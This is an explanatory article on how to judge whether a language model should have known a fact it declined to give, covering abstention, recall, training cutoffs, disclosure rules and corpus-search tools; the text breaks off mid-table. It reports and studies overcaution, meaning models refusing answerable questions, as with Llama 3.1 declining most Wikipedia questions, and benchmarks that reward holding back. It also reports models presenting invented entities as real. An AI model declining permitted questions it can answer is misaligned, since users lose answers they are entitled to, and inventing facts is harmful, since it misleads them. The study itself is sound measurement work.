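# Judging Whether a Language Model Should Have Known a Fact Without Access to Its Training Data

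## What "should have known" means, and why the training data matter

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its facts come from its training corpus, which is all the text its developer trained it on, typically a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Most companies behind the leading models keep that corpus private, which makes it hard to judge a reply of "I don't know" (an abstention). The reply looks the same whether the fact was never in the corpus or the model has it somewhere in its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) but failed to produce it.

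*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines models that give wrong answers to questions such as "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. Suppose instead that a model replies that it does not know. The question is closed-book, meaning that the model has no search engine or document to consult and must answer from its weights alone. Should it have known the answer?

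### How a model comes to answer or decline

Training starts by breaking the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually does. These token probabilities remain available after training, at least in principle, and interfaces that report them usually give their logarithms. Training on a sentence like "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" makes "Boardwalk" more likely after the words that precede it, but does not teach the model to answer "Oasis" when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

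After this first stage, the model continues documents. A second stage, post-training, trains it to answer questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the aim of this stage as moving the model away from autocomplete and from confident falsehoods. Post-training can also teach a model to decline to answer. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, did this with 8,000 trivia questions. They sampled several answers to each question from a Llama 2 chat model and calculated the share that were correct. In their simplest method, the new training example paired the question with one of the model's own correct answers if that share reached a threshold, and otherwise with a stock apology for not being able to answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes this approach as common and warns that it can leave a model declining too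 much or still making things up.

Nobody looks at the corpus in that recipe. The model learns to say "I don't know" to questions like the ones it used to get wrong, and that response is only indirectly connected to what the corpus contained.

### The chain behind an answer

For the model to answer "Oasis", four things normally have to happen: exposure, encoding, recall, and a decision to answer.

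Exposure means that the corpus contains the fact one or more times, in any wording. A page about the Boardwalk and another about the band's early years do not count as exposure if neither connects the two. If there was no exposure, the model abstained because it never saw the fact.

A model has encoded a fact if its weights store it. The usual behavioural evidence is that the model reproduces the fact in a context like the one it learned from. A model can see a fact without storing it, and exposure doesn't guarantee an answer. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models whose main training corpus is public, and picked out the questions that some passage in the corpus answers. Models with around two billion weights gave the exact answer to only 20–25% of those questions that were drawn from Google search queries. The smallest models, with 561 million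 weights, did so for less than 0.5%, and Gu and colleagues suggest that models this small lack the capacity to memorise. That reading is shaky because the same small models got only 2–3% right even with the answering passage in the prompt, so they could barely answer questions at all, whatever they had stored.

Even for the larger models, a wrong closed-book answer doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but couldn't retrieve it. Recall means producing an encoded fact in answer to an ordinary question, and failing to recall an encoded fact is a retrieval failure (of the model's own memory, not of a document search). These failures are common. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models encoded 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts tested but, without extra reasoning, failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third.

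The last step is the decision to answer. A model may decline to answer even though it can produce "Oasis" when made to answer, which is called a withheld answer. There is decent evidence that this step has its own mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in a model's internal activity that track whether it recognises a name. By changing the activity along these directions, they could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't.

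Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured a model's decision to answer or abstain before it had written a word. They took the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. The sign of this margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases, and they traced it to a small set of internal components, a median of 5.2% of the total. The work supports treating the decision as a separate link, but it mainly examined the opposite failure, answering when the model should decline, and doesn't estimate how often a model withholds an answer like "Oasis".

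The chain is a simplification. Several links can be weak at once, since a weakly stored fact is also harder to recall, and a model that recalls it one time in three may sensibly decline to answer. A model can also skip the middle of the chain by guessing from related facts, such as that the Boardwalk was in Manchester and that Oasis is a famous band from Manchester. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues switch off extended reasoning when they test for encoding.

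### Which abstentions count as correct

In a hypothetical version of the Oasis case, the corpus states the fact on three pages. When given the opening of one of those pages, the model fills in "Oasis". When asked the plain question ten times and required to answer each time, it answers "Oasis" four times and names other bands six times. When it isn't required to answer, it abstains. Researchers have used several standards for judging whether abstaining is correct, and those standards give different results for this model.

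One standard depends only on the question. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no available answer, for example because they omit necessary information or concern events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which the corpus is said to contain no text). The Oasis question has a settled and fairly old answer, so by this standard the abstention is a mistake, as it would be for any recent model.

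Under an exposure standard, a model should have known a fact if the fact was in its training corpus. Gu and colleagues divide their questions this way. Three pages in the corpus contain this fact, so again the model should have known it.

Encoding and recall standards look at the model, and the difference between them comes down to "some" versus "every". The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) writes P(a|q) for the probability that the model gives the right answer *a* to wording *q*. A fact lies within the model's "parametric" boundary if P(a|q) exceeds a threshold for at least one possible wording. It lies within the "outward" boundary if P(a|q) exceeds the threshold for every wording the evaluator has tried. The Oasis fact passes the first test, thanks to the page opening, and fails the second if the threshold is one half. On the outward standard, then, the model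 was right to abstain. (The parametric test has an awkward property: nobody can try every possible wording, so a run of failures never quite proves that the fact is absent.)

A fifth standard concerns whether the model should answer or decline. Kalai and colleagues point out that a suitable penalty for wrong answers makes answering better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds some threshold *t*. With a success rate of four in ten, the model should decline if *t* is 0.4 or more. With a success rate of six in ten and a *t* of 0.75, it should still decline, although a recall standard with a threshold of one half would now count the fact as known.

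So the same reply is a failure by three standards and correct by two. No single standard is the true one, because they serve different purposes, and much confusion comes from using one standard to answer a question that calls for another. Someone trying to improve the model needs to know which step failed, because the remedies differ. Calderon and Yona (2026) explain in a plain-language account of their study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, that missing facts call for larger models or more data, while better post-training or more computation at answering time may fix recall failures.

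Judging honesty requires different evidence. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, define epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to one's actual justification. A model that would be wrong six times in ten has little justification for asserting "Oasis", even with three pages in its corpus, because it has no way to check them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the same point about reasoning problems. A model cannot see the correct answer while it works, so it has to decide whether to decline based on how hard the problem seems. In the 44 abstentions examined there, the wording was similar whether declining had avoided an error or had given up a question that less cautious versions of the model often got right. An abstention can therefore be honest and well judged even if the fact was in the corpus. There is reason to question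 an abstention when the model would have answered "Oasis" ten times out of ten. Yang and colleagues' "over-conservativeness score" measures roughly this, using questions that a model answered correctly before honesty training and declines afterwards.

Yang and colleagues define "known" by whether the model answers correctly, without considering the training corpus. They do so partly because most developers disclose so little about their pretraining data, and partly because even a model that fits its data perfectly may be unable to use it flexibly. This is a sensible choice, but it classes the Oasis fact as "unknown" both when the model was never trained on it and when the model stored it but can't retrieve it.

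A fact's obscurity is a poor substitute for evidence of whether a model saw it in training. Şenol and colleagues included 750 true but very obscure facts in their benchmark, expecting that models would probably struggle to access them. Across fourteen models, 23.6% of the replies to these items were correct and unhedged. They note that their "unknown" label reflects the benchmark's rules, not the state of any model. Without the training corpus, which would at least settle whether a model was exposed to a fact, an evaluator has to infer exposure too.

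### Grading a test for what a model knows

Any method of inference makes mistakes, and two rates help describe them. The true-positive rate is the share of target cases that a test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other cases that it flags. Abstention, for example, can be treated as a test for questions that have no available answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models abstained on 85.1% of the items whose correct label was "Unknown" (the true-positive rate) and on 34.5% of the answerable ones (the false-positive rate). The share of abstentions that are correct also depends on the mix of questions. At these rates, it is about 71% if half the questions are unanswerable and about 22% if one in ten is.

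Many tests give a score instead of a yes or no, so the evaluator has to pick a cutoff. A more lenient cutoff raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting the first against the second for every cutoff gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it, the AUC or AUROC, summarises the test in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a simple classifier reading a model's hidden states (its internal activity as it processes a question) separated known from unknown facts with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95.

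A high AUC means only that the scores are in roughly the right order. An AUC of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right about Oasis. The margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured had a respectable average AUROC of 0.811 for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, but at zero, the cutoff that governs the model's behaviour, 27% of the unanswerable questions still fell on the answering side.

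### What each level of access permits

Which tests an evaluator can run depends on how much the developer releases.

| What the evaluator has | Methods this permits |
|---|---|
| Open corpus and weights | Searching the training text itself and counting exposures; data attribution (estimating which training examples caused an output); everything below |
| Open weights only | Reading and altering hidden states; computing the probability of any text the evaluator supplies, which allows the fullest forms of membership inference (statistical tests of whether a text was in the corpus); everything below |
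| An interface returning probabilities | Reading the probabilities of tokens the model generated, sometimes with a few runners-up; limited forms of membership inference; everything below |
| An interface returning text only | Repeated and reworded questions, forced answers, multiple choice, completing a source passage, asking for stated confidence |

Without access to a model's internals, an evaluator can still compare the date of a fact with the model's knowledge cutoff, or search a stand-in corpus, an open text collection used in place of the unpublished training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports searching eight such corpora for 19 strings from its test material and finding only one, but it also states that checks like this cannot prove that a model was never exposed to a text.

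The top row of the table also simplifies what "the corpus" covers. The term usually means the text of the first training stage, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) traces abstentions to individual post-training examples. A developer can publish either set of data without the other.

Most of the best-known models are in the bottom two rows, and they have been moving down. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT was the only leading family that still returned token probabilities. Claude never had, and Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn them for its reasoning models too. That benchmark includes 13 methods that need probabilities, hidden states or other internal readings, and none of them would run on the three leading closed models it covered.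 Access is only somewhat better in the wider market. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned probabilities on request.

Even an interface that returns token probabilities may not return the useful ones. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed interfaces give probabilities for the tokens the model generated but won't score a text that the evaluator supplies. In the Oasis case, the model generated "I don't know", and the evaluator can find out how probable those words were. But the evaluator wants the probability of "Oasis", which the interface won't give unless the first token of "Oasis" is among the alternatives it lists.

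## Cases settled by dates, disclosures or invented names

Before testing a model, an evaluator can ask whether it could have learned the answer at all. This takes almost no effort and settles some questions without a test. If somebody makes up a band and asks where it played its first gig, no training corpus contains the answer, so "I don't know" is right. By contrast, the answer to the Oasis question is decades old and is on Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly train on, so the model very probably saw it.

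Many questions are harder to place, and each kind has its own way of ending up in the wrong pile.

| Kind of question | Example | Could the model have learned the answer? | How the sorting goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | The first gig of a band that never existed | No | The name belongs to something real |
| Event after the cutoff | The encore at a concert held after the model's release | No, if the date is late enough | The cutoff is wrong, or the outcome was easy to guess |
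| Value removed from a supplied document | The fee in a contract with the fee blacked out | No | The value survives elsewhere in the document |
| Obscure true fact | The support act at a minor gig in 1991 | Unclear | The corpus contains more obscure facts than people expect |
| Fact from a source almost certainly trained on | The Oasis question | Almost certainly | The model saw the fact but never stored it |

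Şenol and colleagues built their benchmark, EHQ-3000, around this kind of sorting. It has 3,000 English questions, divided equally among four subjects: invented entities, events after the models' cutoffs, values blacked out of a supplied document, and obscure true facts. EHQ stands for Epistemic Honesty Quotient, a score that rewards models for holding back on such questions. Fifteen models completed the test without search tools or extended reasoning. The analysis excludes one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its provider cut off a third of its answers mid-sentence.

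The benchmark labels all 3,000 items as unknown to every model. Yet the models gave correct, unqualified answers to 4.8% of the post-cutoff items and, as mentioned earlier, 23.6% of the obscure items. The scoring rules allow no correct answer for invented entities or blacked-out values. We can use these two figures to roughly estimate how often the labels are wrong. Correct guesses make the estimates too high, while answers that models knew but didn't give make them too low.

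### Invented names and blacked-out values

Checking that an invented name refers to nothing real takes some work. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used two methods in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for made-up answers. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they recombined words from real names, producing, for example, an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", and checked the results against the databases the words came from. For businesses, events and products, they had two language models propose names and a third combine them, because models often recognise names they invented themselves. They then searched the web to confirm that the names didn't exist.

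Both checks can be wrong. A name missing from one database may still appear in an old paper, and a recombined name has real parts ("lusitanica" is Latin for "Portuguese"). The models also did much worse on the recombined names. GPT-4o gave information about 65.9% of them as if they were real, against 18.7% of the names that models had made up. That is understandable, since no model has learned the name of every beetle species, and most unfamiliar Latin names do belong to a real organism.

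Invented names, such as one for an imaginary beetle, serve as a control because they show how a model behaves when it certainly lacks the answer. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024. Llama 3.1 405B did best on invented names, treating only 6.9% of them as real, but it also declined 56.8% of questions whose answers are on Wikipedia. GPT-4o treated 42.3% of the invented names as real but declined only 4.1% of the Wikipedia questions. GPT-4o was therefore about 14 times as likely to decline an invented name as a Wikipedia question, while Llama 3.1 405B was only 1.6 times as likely. These ratios are crude because the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the answer exists. Even so, an "I don't know" from GPT-4o was far better evidence of a missing fact than one from Llama.

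Blacked-out values make a cleaner test because the evaluator controls the whole document. Şenol and colleagues wrote synthetic documents with one value replaced by a redaction mark. As a control, they restored the value in 259 of the documents and asked again. Across 3,624 pairs, the models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there, which rules out blanket refusal. But this tests how well a model reads a document, and the scores had no detectable correlation with those on the other three categories (though 14 models are too few to rule one out). Reliable reports of missing values are therefore not a reason to trust a model's "I don't know" about Oasis.

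The other three categories have no matching control, so on those questions a model that declines only what it can't answer looks the same as one that declines nearly everything.

### What a stated cutoff means

Developers use "cutoff" for more than one date, and only the end of the training data can rule a fact out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". Anthropic considers the model well informed about events up to that second date. For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's support page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. An evaluator who used the earlier date would rule out a fact from May 2025, even though Haiku may well have trained on it.

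The two dates differ because the corpus has thin coverage of its last months. People go on writing about an event for years, so a corpus that ends in July contains far fewer pages about June than it would if it ended a year later. A fact from those last months may appear in the corpus once or twice, or not at all.

Published papers can also give the wrong cutoff. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, lists the stated cutoff of Claude Opus 4.7 as early 2025, while Anthropic's support page gives January 2026. The error did no harm because the forecasting questions all closed in September 2026 or later, but in a study with a tighter window it would misclassify most of a year's events. Some developers publish no exact date, so Şenol and colleagues had to use a conservative upper limit of 31 January 2026 for DeepSeek V4.

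Asking a model for its cutoff date doesn't help much. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the cutoff of its open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, but the model answered September 2021 when Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues asked it (*LLMLagBench*, 2025).

A model can also learn newer facts after the first training stage. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that a stated cutoff may cover only that stage, while developers collect the user-preference data for later stages afterwards. In their example, GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, replied that it knew of no meeting between Biden and Xi in 2023. When they told it in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. If the model had learned the date in training, the stated cutoff led it to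 withhold the answer the first time. Paleka and colleagues add that newspapers had discussed a November visit in October, so the model could have guessed.

They recommend a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, and they treat the release date as the strict upper limit, since developers rarely change the weights of a released version. The exception is the system prompt, which can supply later facts. Anthropic reportedly included Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration in its chat service's system prompt when the model's cutoff was November 2024. A closed-book test therefore has to control the system prompt as well as switch off search.

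### Estimating the effective cutoff

A corpus that runs to 2023 may consist mostly of older text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that a model matches most closely. A model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and news.

To find the one for Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of its most-edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, it is

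perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The method discards the highest and lowest 2.5% of each month's measurements and averages the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. The method doesn't require the training corpus, but it needs the model's probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, so in practice it works on open-weight models.

For models trained on the Pile, an open corpus that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, the method gave March 2020. For the RedPajama models it gave mid-2019, even though their corpus includes a March 2023 copy. Cheng and colleagues searched that corpus and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose recent crawls still contain plenty of old text. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters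 often miss copies that differ only in small details such as spacing.

A model can have an early effective cutoff even when its training data includes later material. The 2023 articles were in the RedPajama corpus, but older versions outnumbered them. If a fact changed between 2019 and 2023, the model may well give the outdated answer. If a fact first appeared in 2022, the model probably had fewer chances to learn it. That makes an abstention more excusable but doesn't show that the fact was absent from the training data.

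Pęzik and colleagues estimate cutoffs for closed models from their answers alone. They wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, and told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2. They then used a changepoint algorithm to find dates at which the average score dropped abruptly, without specifying the number of drops in advance.

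| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Detected drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the drop comes ten months before the stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate was 28.7% before February 2023 and 46.8% between the two drops. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a limited amount of newer text.

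That reading may be wrong. The results show a drop in February 2023 for at least thirteen models from nine companies, including Meta, Mistral, Google and Amazon, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. A change in the questions around that date, or in the web data they all use, seems more likely. The final drops vary much more between models and often fall within a few months of the stated cutoffs, so they deserve more trust.

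A model that declines every question about 2025 will show a drop at the end of 2024, whatever its corpus contains. Using that drop to excuse the model's abstentions about 2025 is circular, because the abstentions caused the drop. Pęzik and colleagues record refusals separately because of this problem, but doing so doesn't reveal what the model would have answered. An estimate from perplexity, where the evaluator can get one, avoids this circularity.

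### Using dates in practice

A model running without search could not have known about an event after its release date, unless the answer was predictable. That exception rules out many questions. Pęzik and colleagues had a model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports and kept only a fifth of them after checking by hand. They rejected, for example, a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Some suitable questions are still easy to guess, such as which of two players won a tennis semi-final.

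An event between a model's stated cutoff and its release date is unlikely to be in the training corpus, but it could be. If the event happened in the last few months before the cutoff, the model's abstention tells us little. If it happened well before the cutoff, the date shows only that the model could have seen the fact, and we need other evidence to judge whether the model should have known it.

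*FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between what a model knows and what a document tells it, uses dates to help separate known facts from unknown ones. One set of 1,827 items ends in April 2024, and another of 1,802 items begins in November 2024. The benchmark leaves out the months in between, when it is less clear what a model should know. It also tests each question first without a supporting passage to see whether the model can answer it, so dates alone never decide what counts as known. This check identifies facts the model will produce, but not facts it knows and withholds.

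Models got 4.8% of the post-cutoff items in EHQ-3000 right, a share small enough that guessable outcomes could explain much of it. All of those events came after the latest recorded cutoff for any model in the study, though recorded cutoffs are only stated ones.

### Facts the model very probably saw

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues make the opposite assumption for Wikipedia, that most advanced models trained on it, and they call an abstention on a Wikipedia question a "false refusal". They generate 5,000 new questions for each test so that no model can have memorised them. They rank about 45,000 pages by how central they are in the network of links between pages, as a stand-in for how often the content appears in a corpus. Then they divide the pages into ten bands, draw 500 from each, and have a model write a question from a random section of each page drawn. In a checked sample, 2.8%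 of the model-written reference answers were wrong.

Wikipedia is probably in the corpus. RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, excluded everything from wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in it that had been copied onto other sites. A detail is less likely to be in the corpus if an editor added it recently or only one page mentions it.

"False refusal" is a less happy term, because it applies the exposure standard and skips the question of whether the model stored anything. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83.1% of the Wikipedia questions, and the 405B version of the same model declined 56.8%. If both trained on much the same text, the smaller one probably stored less of it, and many of its refusals were accurate reports. Refusals also rose as the pages became more obscure. (The benchmark WikiProfile, which Calderon and colleagues also built from Wikipedia, tests for storage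 directly.)

An obscure fact from outside Wikipedia is best labeled "undecided", because neither presumption works. The EHQ-3000 figure suggests that an evaluator who presumes the model never saw such a fact will be wrong at least about a quarter of the time across those 14 models, guesses aside.

### What wrong labels do to a score

EHQ-3000 shows how much damage a wrong label can do. Let A be the share of items on which a model abstains or hedges, C the share it answers correctly without hedging, and W the share it answers wrongly without hedging, so that A + C + W = 1. The score has three parts:

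- EHQ1 = A, the rate of holding back.
- EHQ2 = A + C, the rate of avoiding an unqualified false answer.
- EHQ3 measures how well stated confidence matches accuracy on the answers the model gave.

Şenol and colleagues combine them with weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, which comes to

EHQ = 0.75A + 0.45C + 0.25 × EHQ3

With EHQ3 held fixed, an abstention scores 0.75, a correct answer 0.45 and a wrong answer 0. This would be harmless if every item were beyond the model's knowledge, because only a lucky guess could be correct. But when an item is mislabelled and the model knows the answer, giving it scores 0.30 less than abstaining.

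C averaged 7.1% across the 14 models, so this penalty lowered the composite score by about 0.02, which is small compared with the range from 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.81 (Claude Sonnet 5). The effect on EHQ1 is much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.861 for holding back, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.737. About three-fifths of that gap exists because Sonnet gave correct, unqualified answers to 10.3% of the items and Haiku to only 2.7%, so much of Sonnet's apparent lack of restraint was knowledge.

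Items that a model knows but declines do more harm, because they leave no trace in the results. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the items, declines a share *r* of those it doesn't know, and declines a share *a* of those it does. Then

A = (1 − k)r + ka

Suppose a hypothetical model X declines 80% of what it doesn't know and only 10% of what it does, while a model Y declines 70% of everything. X is better on both counts. If they know 5% of the items, X scores 0.765 and Y scores 0.70, so X correctly ranks first. If they know 25%, X falls to 0.625 while Y stays at 0.70. The order reverses once the models know more than one item in seven. Label errors at the rate seen for post-cutoff events would not change the correct ranking, but errors at the rate seen for obscure facts would reverse it. Removing every item that a model answers correctly would only partly fix this, because the known items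 it declines would remain and still earn credit. Şenol and colleagues accept that a score like theirs needs a companion test on answerable questions.

The response labels contain errors too. Two people independently classified a sample of 560 responses, and the study's corresponding author settled their 25 disagreements with some help from AI. The automatic classifier understated the rate of holding back by about 14 percentage points compared with the resulting labels, so some of the "unqualified" correct answers were probably hedged.

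If a model says "I don't know" and then reports 98% confidence, that figure is no sign that it withheld an answer, and it is not a 98% chance that anything the model said is right. In a separate turn after each reply, Şenol and colleagues asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and told the model to report 0 if the reply had given no substantive answer. After abstaining, models followed this instruction between 6.9% and 79.6% of the time, with a median of 35.6%. When they didn't follow it, eleven models mostly reported 100, apparently as a yes-or-no flag. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly reported figures such as 95 to 98, which plausibly expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. Şenol and colleagues now leave these figures out of EHQ3, which changed individual models' scores on that part by as much as 0.225.

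### What developers disclose about training data

At the end of 2026, there are three main places to look up what a developer trained on, but none is detailed enough to show whether the training data included a particular fact.

Developers' own model documentation is the oldest kind of disclosure and usually the vaguest. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages up to February 2025, private data from third parties, data from contractors and from users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The date is the useful part for judging whether the model should have known a fact.

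California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that the law covers 12 categories of information and that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted documents, with OpenAI's briefly addressing each category. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, notes in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law sets out no enforcement procedure or penalties. The legal commentator Sokhansanj reports that xAI, the developer of Grok, has sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it forces the disclosure of trade secrets.

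The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The template calls for the large public datasets, the names of the crawlers and the period of collection. It also calls for a list of the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, according to wording quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

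The summaries providers have published fall well short of that. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, keeps a tracker called *GPAI Training Transparency*. It lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but have none. It grades the summaries for the leading closed models around C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The top grades go to small open projects such as Pleias. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could check which pages they meant.

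The summary for Claude Opus 5 is typical. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists types of site, such as technical documentation and "predominantly text-based reference sites", and top-level domains such as .com and .org, instead of the domain names the template calls for. It puts the amount of text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest band on the form. Other sources include licensed collections, user chats, synthetic text and physical books. The dates are more helpful. Anthropic collected some of the data up to July 2026, the month of the model's release, but lists May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. The later date moves an abstention about an event in June from "impossible" to "possible".

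Even a complete list of domains would not show whether a particular fact was in the training data. A listed domain shows that the provider took something from the site, but the crawler may have missed the right page, the page may not have contained the fact that day, or filtering may have removed the page. A domain's absence from the list is even weaker evidence, because the template lets providers leave out 90% of domains, and the fact could have come from a book, a licensed archive or a copy on another site, as the Wikipedia articles in RefinedWeb did.

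A named dataset with a version number is much more useful when it is public, because an evaluator can then search the text.

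## Searching the training text or a stand-in for it

A training corpus can contain trillions of tokens, too many to scan for every question, so search tools sort the text once in advance. An evaluator with an open corpus can then look up the Oasis fact in a fraction of a second and read the pages that state it. An evaluator of a closed model can search only a stand-in corpus, and the results need more interpretation.

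### How exact search works

The search engine infini-gram counts how often a phrase of any length appears in a corpus (Liu, Min and colleagues, *Infini-gram*, 2024). It uses a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given token to the end of the text, so a text has as many suffixes as tokens. The array sorts the suffixes alphabetically and lists their starting positions in that order. Here is the list for "to be or not to be", with the words numbered from 0 to 5.

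| Start | Suffix | Word before it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | be | to |
| 1 | be or not to be | to |
| 3 | not to be | or |
| 2 | or not to be | be |
| 4 | to be | not |
| 0 | to be or not to be | (none) |

Every occurrence of a phrase is the start of some suffix, and alphabetical order puts those suffixes next to each other. To count "to be", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it and counts the rows in that range, which here gives two. It finds each end of the range by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes only about 40 steps even for a list of 1.4 trillion entries. The starting positions also show which document each hit came from, so the evaluator can read it in context.

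The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for its entry in the sorted list. For RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes about 10 terabytes of disk, and one large machine built it in two days. Counting how often a phrase occurs takes under 20 milliseconds on average, even for a phrase of 1,000 tokens. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, the public service now covers several open corpora, including Dolma (2.6 trillion tokens) and the full training data (4.6 trillion tokens) of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

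Common Crawl is much larger, at about 1,000 terabytes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index compact enough for text on that scale. Instead of the original text, the index stores the last column of the table above, which lists what comes just before each suffix. (The real index uses single bytes, not words.) Identical entries tend to end up together, as the two "to"s do, so the column compresses well. The rearrangement is reversible, so the program can rebuild any passage from it. The index also keeps only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array, and the program computes the others when it needs them.

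The resulting index is 0.44 times the size of the text, about a fourteenth of what a full suffix array would need. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine. Searching is slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds to count a string of ten characters or fewer and between 8 and 25 seconds for one of 1,000 characters. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page lists seven Common Crawl releases, from January to July 2025, alongside the Pile and DCLM-baseline, a filtered training set drawn from Common Crawl.

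Both tools start from a phrase the evaluator supplies. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, start from a model's output and look for its wording in the training data. Their system covers every training stage of the OLMo models it serves, about 3.2 billion documents, and works in five steps:

1. It finds the stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data, keeping only those that aren't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
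2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch. Long stretches with unusual words get the lowest values, and the system keeps the lowest, about one for every 20 tokens of output.
3. It retrieves up to ten snippets of training text for each remaining stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword score that rewards a document for containing the search words, especially the rare ones.

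Testing every possible stretch in the first step would take too long, but because the list is sorted, one lookup for each starting position is enough. If a phrase isn't in the list, the lookup ends where it would have been, and the longest partial match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries. The first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average for responses of about 458 tokens.

A match shows only that the same words occur in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output or as support for it. Gradient-based data attribution does try to identify causes. OLMoTrace is also little use when the model answers "I don't know", because finding those words in the corpus tells the evaluator nothing about Oasis. The evaluator has to search for the answer the model didn't give and guess how the corpus might have worded it.

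### One fact in several wordings

The table shows a made-up corpus of seven passages, five of which state the Oasis fact. The last three columns show which passages each query would find.

| Passage | States the fact? | The exact sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" | "Oasis" and "Boardwalk" | Both names, plus "first gig", "first concert" or "debut" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. | Yes | Hit | Hit | Hit |
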